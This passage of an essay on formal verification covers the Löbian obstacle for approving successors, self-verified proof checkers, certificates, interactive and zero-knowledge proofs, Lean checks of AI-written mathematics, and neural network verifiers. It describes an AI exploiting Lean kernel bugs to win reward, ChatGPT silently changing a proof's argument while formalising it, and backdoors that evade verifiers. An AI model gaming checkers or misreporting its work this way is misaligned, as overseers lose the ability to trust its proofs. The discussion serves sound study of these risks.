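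We could change the rule so that the system approves a successor if T proves that every action the successor takes will have a safety proof in T. The boiler system can meet this condition easily, because the successor acts only on proofs. But the new rule guarantees safety only if T's theorems about safety are true, and someone outside the system has to judge that.

### Proof checkers verified in stronger systems

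People who build proof assistants face a similar problem when they want to prove that the assistant's own kernel is correct. HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), has a kernel of about 400 lines of code. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. Since HOL can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, he proved two neighbouring results:

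- HOL with an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

In both proofs, Harrison defined the kernel's formulas and its ten rules of inference inside HOL, interpreted every type as a set, and showed that each rule yields only true statements from true ones. Some formula is false under this interpretation, so the rules can't prove it.

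The interpretation needs enough sets. If the basic type of individuals has a single member, every type is finite, and HOL can construct all the sets required. With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers, and the types include the sets of individuals, the sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that a collection large enough to hold them all exists, so the extra axiom asserts that one does. ZF proves that such a collection exists, so mathematicians who accept ZF have no reason to doubt the axiom.

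The second result is about a weaker logic than the one people use, but it is still valuable. According to Harrison, almost all the bugs in versions of HOL's code involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

A flaw in HOL Light might have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear only in this proof, and another program can translate HOL Light's proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check. The verification didn't cover the rules for introducing definitions. It also assumed that the model matched the real code and that the programming language, compiler, operating system and hardware worked correctly. Harrison knew of one actual gap. The language lets a program alter a string after creating it, which weakens the protection around the kernel.

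Later work closed some of these gaps. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and proved that an implementation of the kernel in the language CakeML follows the logic. Kumar (2016) designed a verified kernel to run on a verified implementation of CakeML, so that the compiler no longer has to be taken on trust.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete proof checker for Lean, written in Lean. It is 20 to 50% slower than Lean's original checker and can check all of Lean's mathematical library. Carneiro describes only initial steps towards proving that it is correct. The MetaCoq project has gone further for Rocq, then called Coq. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a type checker for most of Coq's core language, assuming that simplifying a well-typed expression always ends. This assumption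 implies that Coq is consistent, so if Coq is consistent, it can't prove the assumption.

Each of these soundness proofs rests on an assumption that the verified system can't prove, such as that a larger collection of sets exists or that simplification terminates. If that assumption is true, and the formal model describes the actual program and machine, then the checker accepts only what its logic permits. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the theorems people check are the ones they need. Harrison remarks in the slides for his paper that mistakes in specification and modelling are more likely than bugs in provers.

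### When the specification can be checked directly

The Löbian obstacle arises when a successor's safety depends on the truth of whatever it will prove, which isn't the case for many successors. Suppose the new boiler controller uses elaborate reasoning to save fuel, but keeps the first instruction, which outputs "open" for every reading above 800. The old system can prove from that instruction alone that the new one meets the requirement. The proof doesn't depend on the successor's theory, so it holds even if that theory is inconsistent.

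The same is true of a successor whose proposed outputs must pass a fixed filter, as long as the filter can test the requirement. A fixed checker for updates also avoids the obstacle, because no version of the system has to prove that the checker's logic is sound. The designers judge that once, perhaps with a proof like Harrison's in a stronger theory. However, the system can never adopt a stronger logic on its own. This limit matters little for a boiler controller, since Peano arithmetic is already far stronger than most proofs about programs require.

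Some recent AI systems also keep part of the design fixed, but they use statistical tests instead of proofs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent with a base model that never changes. The agent can modify only a small add-on and the software around the model. Each modification has to pass a gate that issues a checkable certificate and keeps the risk of error within a fixed limit. The gate can only select among behaviours that the base model already produces, so this agent has less room to improve than one with a fixed proof checker would.

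The obstacle remains serious when a system must approve successors as capable as itself, without outside help, for tasks whose requirements nobody can write as a test on outputs or a property of the program's text. If a successor may redesign the whole plant whenever it can prove the new design safe, the parent system has no first instruction to inspect and must rely on the successor's future proofs.

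## Can one output be checked without trusting the system that produced it?

You can rely on one of a program's answers without verifying the whole program. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by writing it as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly needed three years of Sundays to find these factors. Anyone can multiply them in a few minutes, and this check works just as well if the factors come from a faulty computer.

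Cole's factors are a certificate, which is extra data that lets someone check a result without repeating or trusting the computation. Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to everything a program does. A certificate for one answer is often much simpler because nobody has to reason about the program. It also establishes something different from an output claim, because Cole's factors show that the result is right, however it was found.

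### Certificates for "yes" and "no"

Computers have found many answers that people can check by hand. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of four positive fifth powers. A computer search in 1966 found that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5 (Hales, 2013, *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*). This equation refutes the conjecture whether or not the search program had bugs.

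A search that finds nothing is harder to trust. In 1989 Clement Lam finished a search for a projective plane of order 10, an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines with eleven points on each line, in which any two lines share exactly one point. The search took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer, and the answer was that no such plane exists. Lam refused to call the result a proof. Hales quotes him as saying that it is "extremely easy to make programming mistakes" and that the result desperately needed independent verification.

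A certifying algorithm avoids Lam's difficulty by returning a certificate with every answer. Euclid's method, for example, finds that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. An extended version also returns the numbers −1 and 3, which satisfy −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 divides the left side of this equation, so it also divides 6. Since 6 itself divides both, it is the greatest common divisor. The user can check this with only a few multiplications and divisions.

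Satisfiability solvers produce certificates on a much larger scale. These programs look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "p or q", "not p or q" and "not q or r". Here the solver could answer that p is false and q and r are true, and the user can check each condition against these values.

If we add the condition "not r", no values of p, q and r satisfy all the conditions. The solver can show this with a log of its reasoning. The first step derives q from "p or q" and "not p or q". The second derives r from q and "not q or r", which contradicts "not r". A checker can verify each line of the log without any information about how the solver chose its steps.

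The most famous of these logs concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that we can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that we can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The certificate for the first result is a list of colours that fits into one kilobyte, while the certificate for the second took up about 200 terabytes.

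Complexity theorists doubt that "no" answers always have short certificates, but nobody has proved that some don't. Even a long certificate is better than none, which is what Lam's search left. When Curtis Bright and his colleagues repeated Lam's search in 2020 with solvers that write logs, they confirmed Lam's conclusion but found inconsistencies in his search and in a later one.

### Freivalds' check

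Sometimes a checker can do without a certificate if it can toss coins. Suppose a supplier multiplies two large square matrices A and B for us and returns a matrix C. Multiplying them again would take as long as the original calculation. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check:

1. Choose a vector r whose entries are 0s and 1s, by tossing a coin for each.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A.
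3. Compute Cr, and reject C if it differs from A(Br).

Let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50). Cr is (22, 51), so we reject C. The vector (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, because they multiply the wrong entry by 0. If we choose r at random from these four vectors, with equal chances, we detect the error with probability 1/2.

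A wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose its entry in row i and column j isn't 0. C passes only if every entry of Dr is 0. Once we have tossed the coins for all the other entries of r, changing r's jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr, so at most one of the two values can make it 0. A wrong product passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 2^20, less than one in a million.

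Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check take 6 × 10^9, about 170 times fewer.

Random tests of a program can miss a rare fault, but Freivalds' bound holds for every A, B and C, even those chosen to deceive us, because the only randomness is in our own coin tosses. But we have to toss the coins after the supplier has committed to C, since a supplier who knew r in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes.

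### One round of the sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, a checker questions a supplier over several rounds, using random numbers so that the supplier can't prepare for the questions. Many interactive proofs are based on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. It verifies the sum of a polynomial's values at a very large number of points.

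As a small example, let g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 4, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The supplier claims that the four values of g, which are 4, 5, 6 and 10, add up to 25. We calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The supplier adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 9.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for x, gets 9 and 16, and confirms that they add up to 25.
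3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 30, and puts it in for x. This gives 219, or 17 modulo 101.
4. The supplier now has to show that g(30, 0) + g(30, 1) = 17.

The new claim has one fewer variable. In the next round, the supplier sends a formula for g(30, y). The checker tests it in the same way and picks a random value for y. No variables remain, so the checker can compute g directly at that point and compare the result with the value the supplier's formula gives.

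Suppose the supplier had claimed that the sum is 26. The true formula 7x + 9 would then fail step 2, so the supplier would have to send a false one, such as 8x + 9. Two different linear formulas agree for at most one value of x modulo 101. Unless the checker happens to pick that value, the supplier must defend another false claim in the next round, and the last false claim fails when the checker computes g. The chance that the checker accepts the false sum is at most 2 in 101. Real protocols make this chance negligible by using primes much larger than 101.

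With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the protocol still takes only 30 rounds and the checker computes g once.

Adi Shamir used this method in 1990 to show that interactive proofs can handle every problem in PSPACE, including whether a program with limited memory is safe. So even if a safe program has no written proof of moderate length, a sufficiently powerful supplier could convince an ordinary computer that the program is safe, with an error probability as small as we like. The supplier would generally need an astronomical amount of computing time, so this isn't a practical way to verify software.

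### Proofs that a neural network gave an output

A company that sells access to a large AI model could secretly run a smaller one to save money. The customer can't rerun the model to check the output, because the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. For this situation, cryptographers have built succinct proofs, which are far shorter than a record of the computation.

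The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. Engineers rewrite the network's calculations in whole numbers because the protocols rely on exact arithmetic. Most of the calculations are matrix products, whose entries are sums, so the sum-check protocol applies to them. For other functions, the company can prove that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. To avoid exchanging messages back and forth with every customer, the company uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the checker's random numbers with the output of a hash function, a function that scrambles everything sent so far into a string that looks random.

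Proving times have fallen quickly but are still long. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system zkLLM could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, which has just over 100 million parameters, in less than 25 seconds. The same year, zkPyTorch took about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours to prove.

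Such a proof establishes an output claim, that the model with these weights gives this output for this input. It doesn't show whether the output is true or harmless. If the model outputs the false sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime", the company can still prove that the model produced it. A customer who wants to know whether the number is prime would do better to multiply Cole's factors, which shows that it isn't.

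### Models that prove their answers right

In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to show a fixed checker that the answer is correct. The checker is sound for every input, so it rejects a wrong answer with high probability, however badly the model was trained. The model only has to succeed on most inputs of the kind it will receive.

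Researchers trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to supply two more numbers that certify the answer. For 48 and 18, the divisor is 6 and the certifying numbers are −1 and 3, since −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. When the model learned only from examples of accepted proofs, the checker accepted its proofs about 60% of the time, although nearly all its answers were right. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's method to the examples raised the acceptance rate to about 96%.

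The user can discard any answer that fails the check, so a failure wastes time but does no harm. But someone has to write the checker, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition is easy to write for common divisors, but nobody knows how to write one for a request such as "write a fair summary of this dispute".

### Are random and cryptographic checks proofs?

Twenty successful rounds of Freivalds' check do not formally prove that AB = C, because C could still be wrong. But if C is right, we could prove that formally by writing out the whole multiplication. The random vectors only save us that work.

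The one-in-a-million figure is an upper limit on the chance that a wrong product passes, but it is easily misread as the chance that a product that has passed is wrong. If a supplier sends only wrong products, any that passes is certainly wrong, and with enough attempts one may pass. To judge a product that has passed, we also need some idea of how often the supplier is wrong and how many attempts there were. We also need to know that the supplier couldn't predict our coin tosses, which is an empirical question.

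Mathematicians generally don't accept evidence from random checks as proof. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that this preference has no good epistemic basis, since people often make mistakes in long deductive proofs too. He is right that the risk of error can't fully explain the preference. But readers can look for the mistake in a deductive proof, whereas a random check can go wrong without any faulty step in its record.

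The Fiat-Shamir transform weakens the guarantee of an interactive proof, which limits the supplier's chance of cheating however much computing power the supplier has. Once a hash function chooses the numbers instead of the checker, a supplier with unlimited time can try different false messages until the hash gives convenient numbers. False statements therefore have proofs that pass the check, and security depends on nobody being able to find one in a realistic amount of time. This is why cryptographers call these proofs "arguments". Nobody has proved that any hash function is good enough to ensure this security, and doing so would also prove that P ≠ NP.

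In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov demonstrated this danger in a standard protocol based on sum-check. They designed a computation that includes the hash function itself, and produced an accepted proof of a false result about it. The attacker must be able to choose the computation being proved, so the attack is less of a threat when everyone has agreed on an ordinary neural network in advance.

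### What a Lean check of an AI's mathematics establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

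Mathematicians would need years to read all this properly. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Lean's kernel can check those proofs without assuming anything about the model that wrote them, just as anyone can check Cole's factors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs. By the end of November the formalised share was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worried about the majority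 that nobody had verified in Lean. Lean coverage is also uneven. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found a Lean check for only one of the thirty manuscripts he looked at in his area, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement written without accounting for such conventions can be much easier to prove than the intended one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

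OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had solved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which is whether certain equations in particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists compared the Lean formalisation with the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't have to, as long as the formal statement and its definitions were right and the kernel had accepted the proof.

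The axioms also need checking, because an author could add the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. A collection of 129 projects on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only three axioms. One is a version of the axiom of choice, another concerns when two propositions count as equal, and the third concerns how to form new types by treating some objects as the same. The collection also bans "sorry", a keyword that tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

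### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean check may not verify the paper that accompanies it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which confirmed that the theorem is true but left the error in the original proof undetected.

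They found similar differences in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it uses m + 5, and its proof is different. A second estimate also differs in statement and proof. Revising Lean code until the kernel accepts it does not require a system to preserve the original argument.

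Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem seems secure, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma has to check it separately.

They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all possible texts and does not prevent anyone from checking a particular one, as they did themselves. *Unit* (2026) describes a type checker meant to help with such comparisons by matching each lemma in a detailed written proof with a declaration in the formal one. A person still has to judge whether the matched parts mean the same thing.

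Formalising proofs may become routine. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, reports that the AI company Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and could do it in 30 hours by November. In the same month, the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. It reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers.

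### Bugs in the checker

All these results depend on Lean's kernel, and two serious bugs were discovered in it in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), this bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug didn't affect users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

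The other bug was worse because comparator users were vulnerable too. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain type definitions. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of his report.

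Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a bug in a function that cuts up strings made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked.

The usual defence is to check a proof with several kernels. Lean's developers host independent ones, written by different people in different programming languages, and a disagreement between them reveals a bug. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, since fixed. According to Lean's notes on the repair, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both.

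An honest mathematician is very unlikely to stumble on such a combination. An AI system whose training rewards it whenever the kernel accepts a proof is more like an adversary, because exploiting a bug may be easier for it than proving the theorem. But a formal proof is a permanent record, so after developers repair a kernel, anyone can run it again on every old proof.

### Is knowledge from a computer proof empirical?

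Philosophers took up this question after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically. Nobody had surveyed the whole proof, so their confidence depended on evidence that the program and the machine were reliable, much as a physicist's depends on the reliability of an instrument.

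Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who come to trust a genius named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought relying on a computer had the same form, even though we have better reasons to trust computers. Enayat reads him as challenging common assumptions about how proofs give us knowledge, not merely complaining about the length of one proof.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that people who rely on them trust pencil and paper much as others trust a computer. This seems right, and it suggests that if the four-colour theorem is empirical, a good deal of older mathematics is too.

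Tyler Burge went further in 1998, arguing that someone who accepts a computer's result can know a theorem a priori, meaning that the justification doesn't rely on experience. On his view, we are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source presents as true unless we have a reason for doubt. We need our eyes to read the printout, just as we do to read a written proof, but what we see isn't part of the justification in either case. He compared this with the way a mathematician near the end of a long proof relies on remembering the earlier steps, even though "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the proof's premises.

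Burge's view fits a calculator better than it fits OpenAI's manuscripts. The entitlement he describes lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and the withdrawals provided one within a day. The Collatz "disproof" provided a reason to doubt a proof that only Lean's main kernel has accepted. Restoring confidence requires finding out whether other kernels accept the proof and whether the developers have fixed the known bugs, which are empirical questions. Tymoczko therefore seems closer to the truth about knowledge that depends on such checks, although a theorem with a sound proof still follows from the axioms without any premise about computers.

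## How much can be proved about a neural network?

Checking one of a neural network's answers covers only that answer. Knowing in advance how the network will respond to every permitted input requires proving a claim about the network's behaviour.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks this function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". The program is simple to write down, but its weights come from training, so no programmer has the argument for its correctness that Tegmark and Omohundro expect good programmers to have for their code.

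### Decidable but hard

Suppose a network's output must stay below some limit whenever each input lies within a given range. We can't test every input because there are infinitely many. But each ReLU is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs that produce this pattern are the solutions of some linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such inequalities, can determine whether any of these inputs breaks the limit. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, so checking them all always gives an answer.

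Rice's theorem does not prevent us from proving things about these networks, because it rules out a single tool for all programs, and these networks are a very restricted class. It becomes relevant for an agent that calls a network repeatedly and can store unlimited notes. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use exponentials, and nobody knows whether the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

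The number of patterns grows as fast as the number of configurations in the state explosion problem. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that finding a violation is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on that input. To show that finding one is hard, they took the logic problem that satisfiability solvers work on, with conditions such as "p or q or not r", and encoded it as a network.

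In a simple version of the encoding, inputs range from 0 to 1, where 1 means true. The condition "p or q or not r" fails only when p and q are 0 and r is 1. The expression 1 − max(0, r − p − q) is 0 in that case and 1 for every other choice of 0s and 1s. The network's first output adds up one such expression per condition to count how many hold. The network also has an output for each input to detect values between 0 and 1. For p, this output is p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could determine whether the first output can equal the number of conditions while all the others are 0 would solve the logic problem.

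This result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues also wrote a verifier, Reluplex, and tried it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five kinds of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

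Reluplex avoids deciding whether a unit is active or inactive until it has to. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how it keeps a value for every variable, even when some values violate the constraints, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem in two only when a unit needs repeated repairs. Many units never do, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

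### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and its output is h1 + h2. We want to prove that the output is at most 1.5.

We can first try interval arithmetic, which tracks only ranges and gave a false alarm about x + (1,023 − x). Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the ranges don't record that h1 and h2 can't both be positive.

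Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 solves the problem:

- If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0. The output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. The output is x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

So the output never exceeds 1. No smaller limit would be correct, because the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1.

Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, and the two meet at z = −1 and z = 1. Therefore h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, x1 and x2 cancel, so h1 + h2 is at most 1.

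The straight line is not always this accurate. At z = 0 it allows a value of 1/2, although max(0, 0) is 0, and in a deep network such gaps accumulate from layer to layer. Modern verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input region. If these are too weak to prove the requirement, it chooses a unit, treats its active and inactive cases separately, and computes new bounds for each. It splits only unresolved cases further, and stops when it has proved every case or found an input that violates the requirement.

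### What current verifiers can settle

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%) within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

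The following problems from the main track show the range.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within limits | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a sentence and a region around it | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which advice to give | 186 of 186 |
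| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class for slightly altered images | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class for slightly altered images | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class for slightly altered images | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took anywhere from seconds to days to settle, and some runs never finished. The tools have since improved, and three of them now settle all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

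The 94% figure doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because entrants vote on which problems belong in the main track, and the people who propose problems adapt them to the tools. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 problems involve changing only one pixel. The designers of the transformer problems left out images that a simple method could settle, but also made the transformers unusually shallow and narrow.

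For most of these problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the judges accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that demonstrates it. A false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But ACT was wrong on ten problems elsewhere, and the designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so the scores don't show whether ACT's method is better or unsound.

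Certificates, which are logs that a small checker can verify, would settle such doubts. They would make the proofs as trustworthy as those of satisfiability solvers, and the organisers hope eventually to require them. The need is greater now that AI systems write verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used the AI programming tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no penalties in the main track, but its proofs are no easier to check than those of other verifiers.

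### Robustness and honesty

Most of the problems are about local robustness. Given an image and a small number ε, the verifier has to prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values are each within ε of the original's. For the transformers, ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, which is the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The proof covers a huge number of images, but they all look alike to a person, and it doesn't cover a new photograph of the same object.

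Even this modest property is hard to obtain. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained by methods that make proofs easier. One of them labels 57% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label robust for only 35%, with ε = 8/255. The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, and the winner settled 38.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the behaviour of a chatbot. One of them has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier is a separate, much smaller network whose only input is a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box that contained all their lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere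 in the box. A similar classifier for medical questions brought the total to 1,080 boxes. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 and found a counterexample in the other 662.

Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. More importantly, a proof for every box would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer it with a lie.

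To prove that "the model is honest", someone would have to express honesty as a condition on the network's numbers. Roughly speaking, an honest model doesn't assert what it takes to be false. A formal version would need one formula that determines what a text asserts and another that determines, from the values of the model's units, what the model takes to be true. Nobody has an accepted formula for either. The obstacle, as with "causes no harm", is the lack of a definition rather than undecidability. A model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, and any exact definition of honesty would be either true or false of it.

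### The network that actually runs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, a computer that works from left to right gives 1 for 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 but 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, because it rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53.

The order of addition can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, so floating-point numbers do not satisfy the usual axioms for the real numbers. A theorem about a network that computes with real numbers may therefore be false of the deployed network, even if the proof is correct.

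In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added backdoors that respond to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. With the same weights and on the same graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

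They then tried eight well-known verifiers, including an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN. All eight detected the easiest backdoor, but all missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors. This last backdoor never activated on the eight computing set-ups they tested, though a computer that added the numbers in a different order would have triggered it.

A network that nobody has tampered with is unlikely to contain such a trap, but rounding can change the label of an image close to the boundary between two classes. The competition's rules allow for this. The judges run every proposed counterexample on a reference program. If the output breaks the requirement only when they allow an error of 10^-4, the tool that proposed the counterexample keeps its points, but the judges don't count the case against a rival tool's proof that the requirement holds.

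Bound propagation would be reliable if the verifier used the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues point out that this requires a deterministic computer whose details the verifier knows, and they don't offer such a verifier. Others are working on guarantees that account for rounding, as the title of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) indicates. Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

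### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

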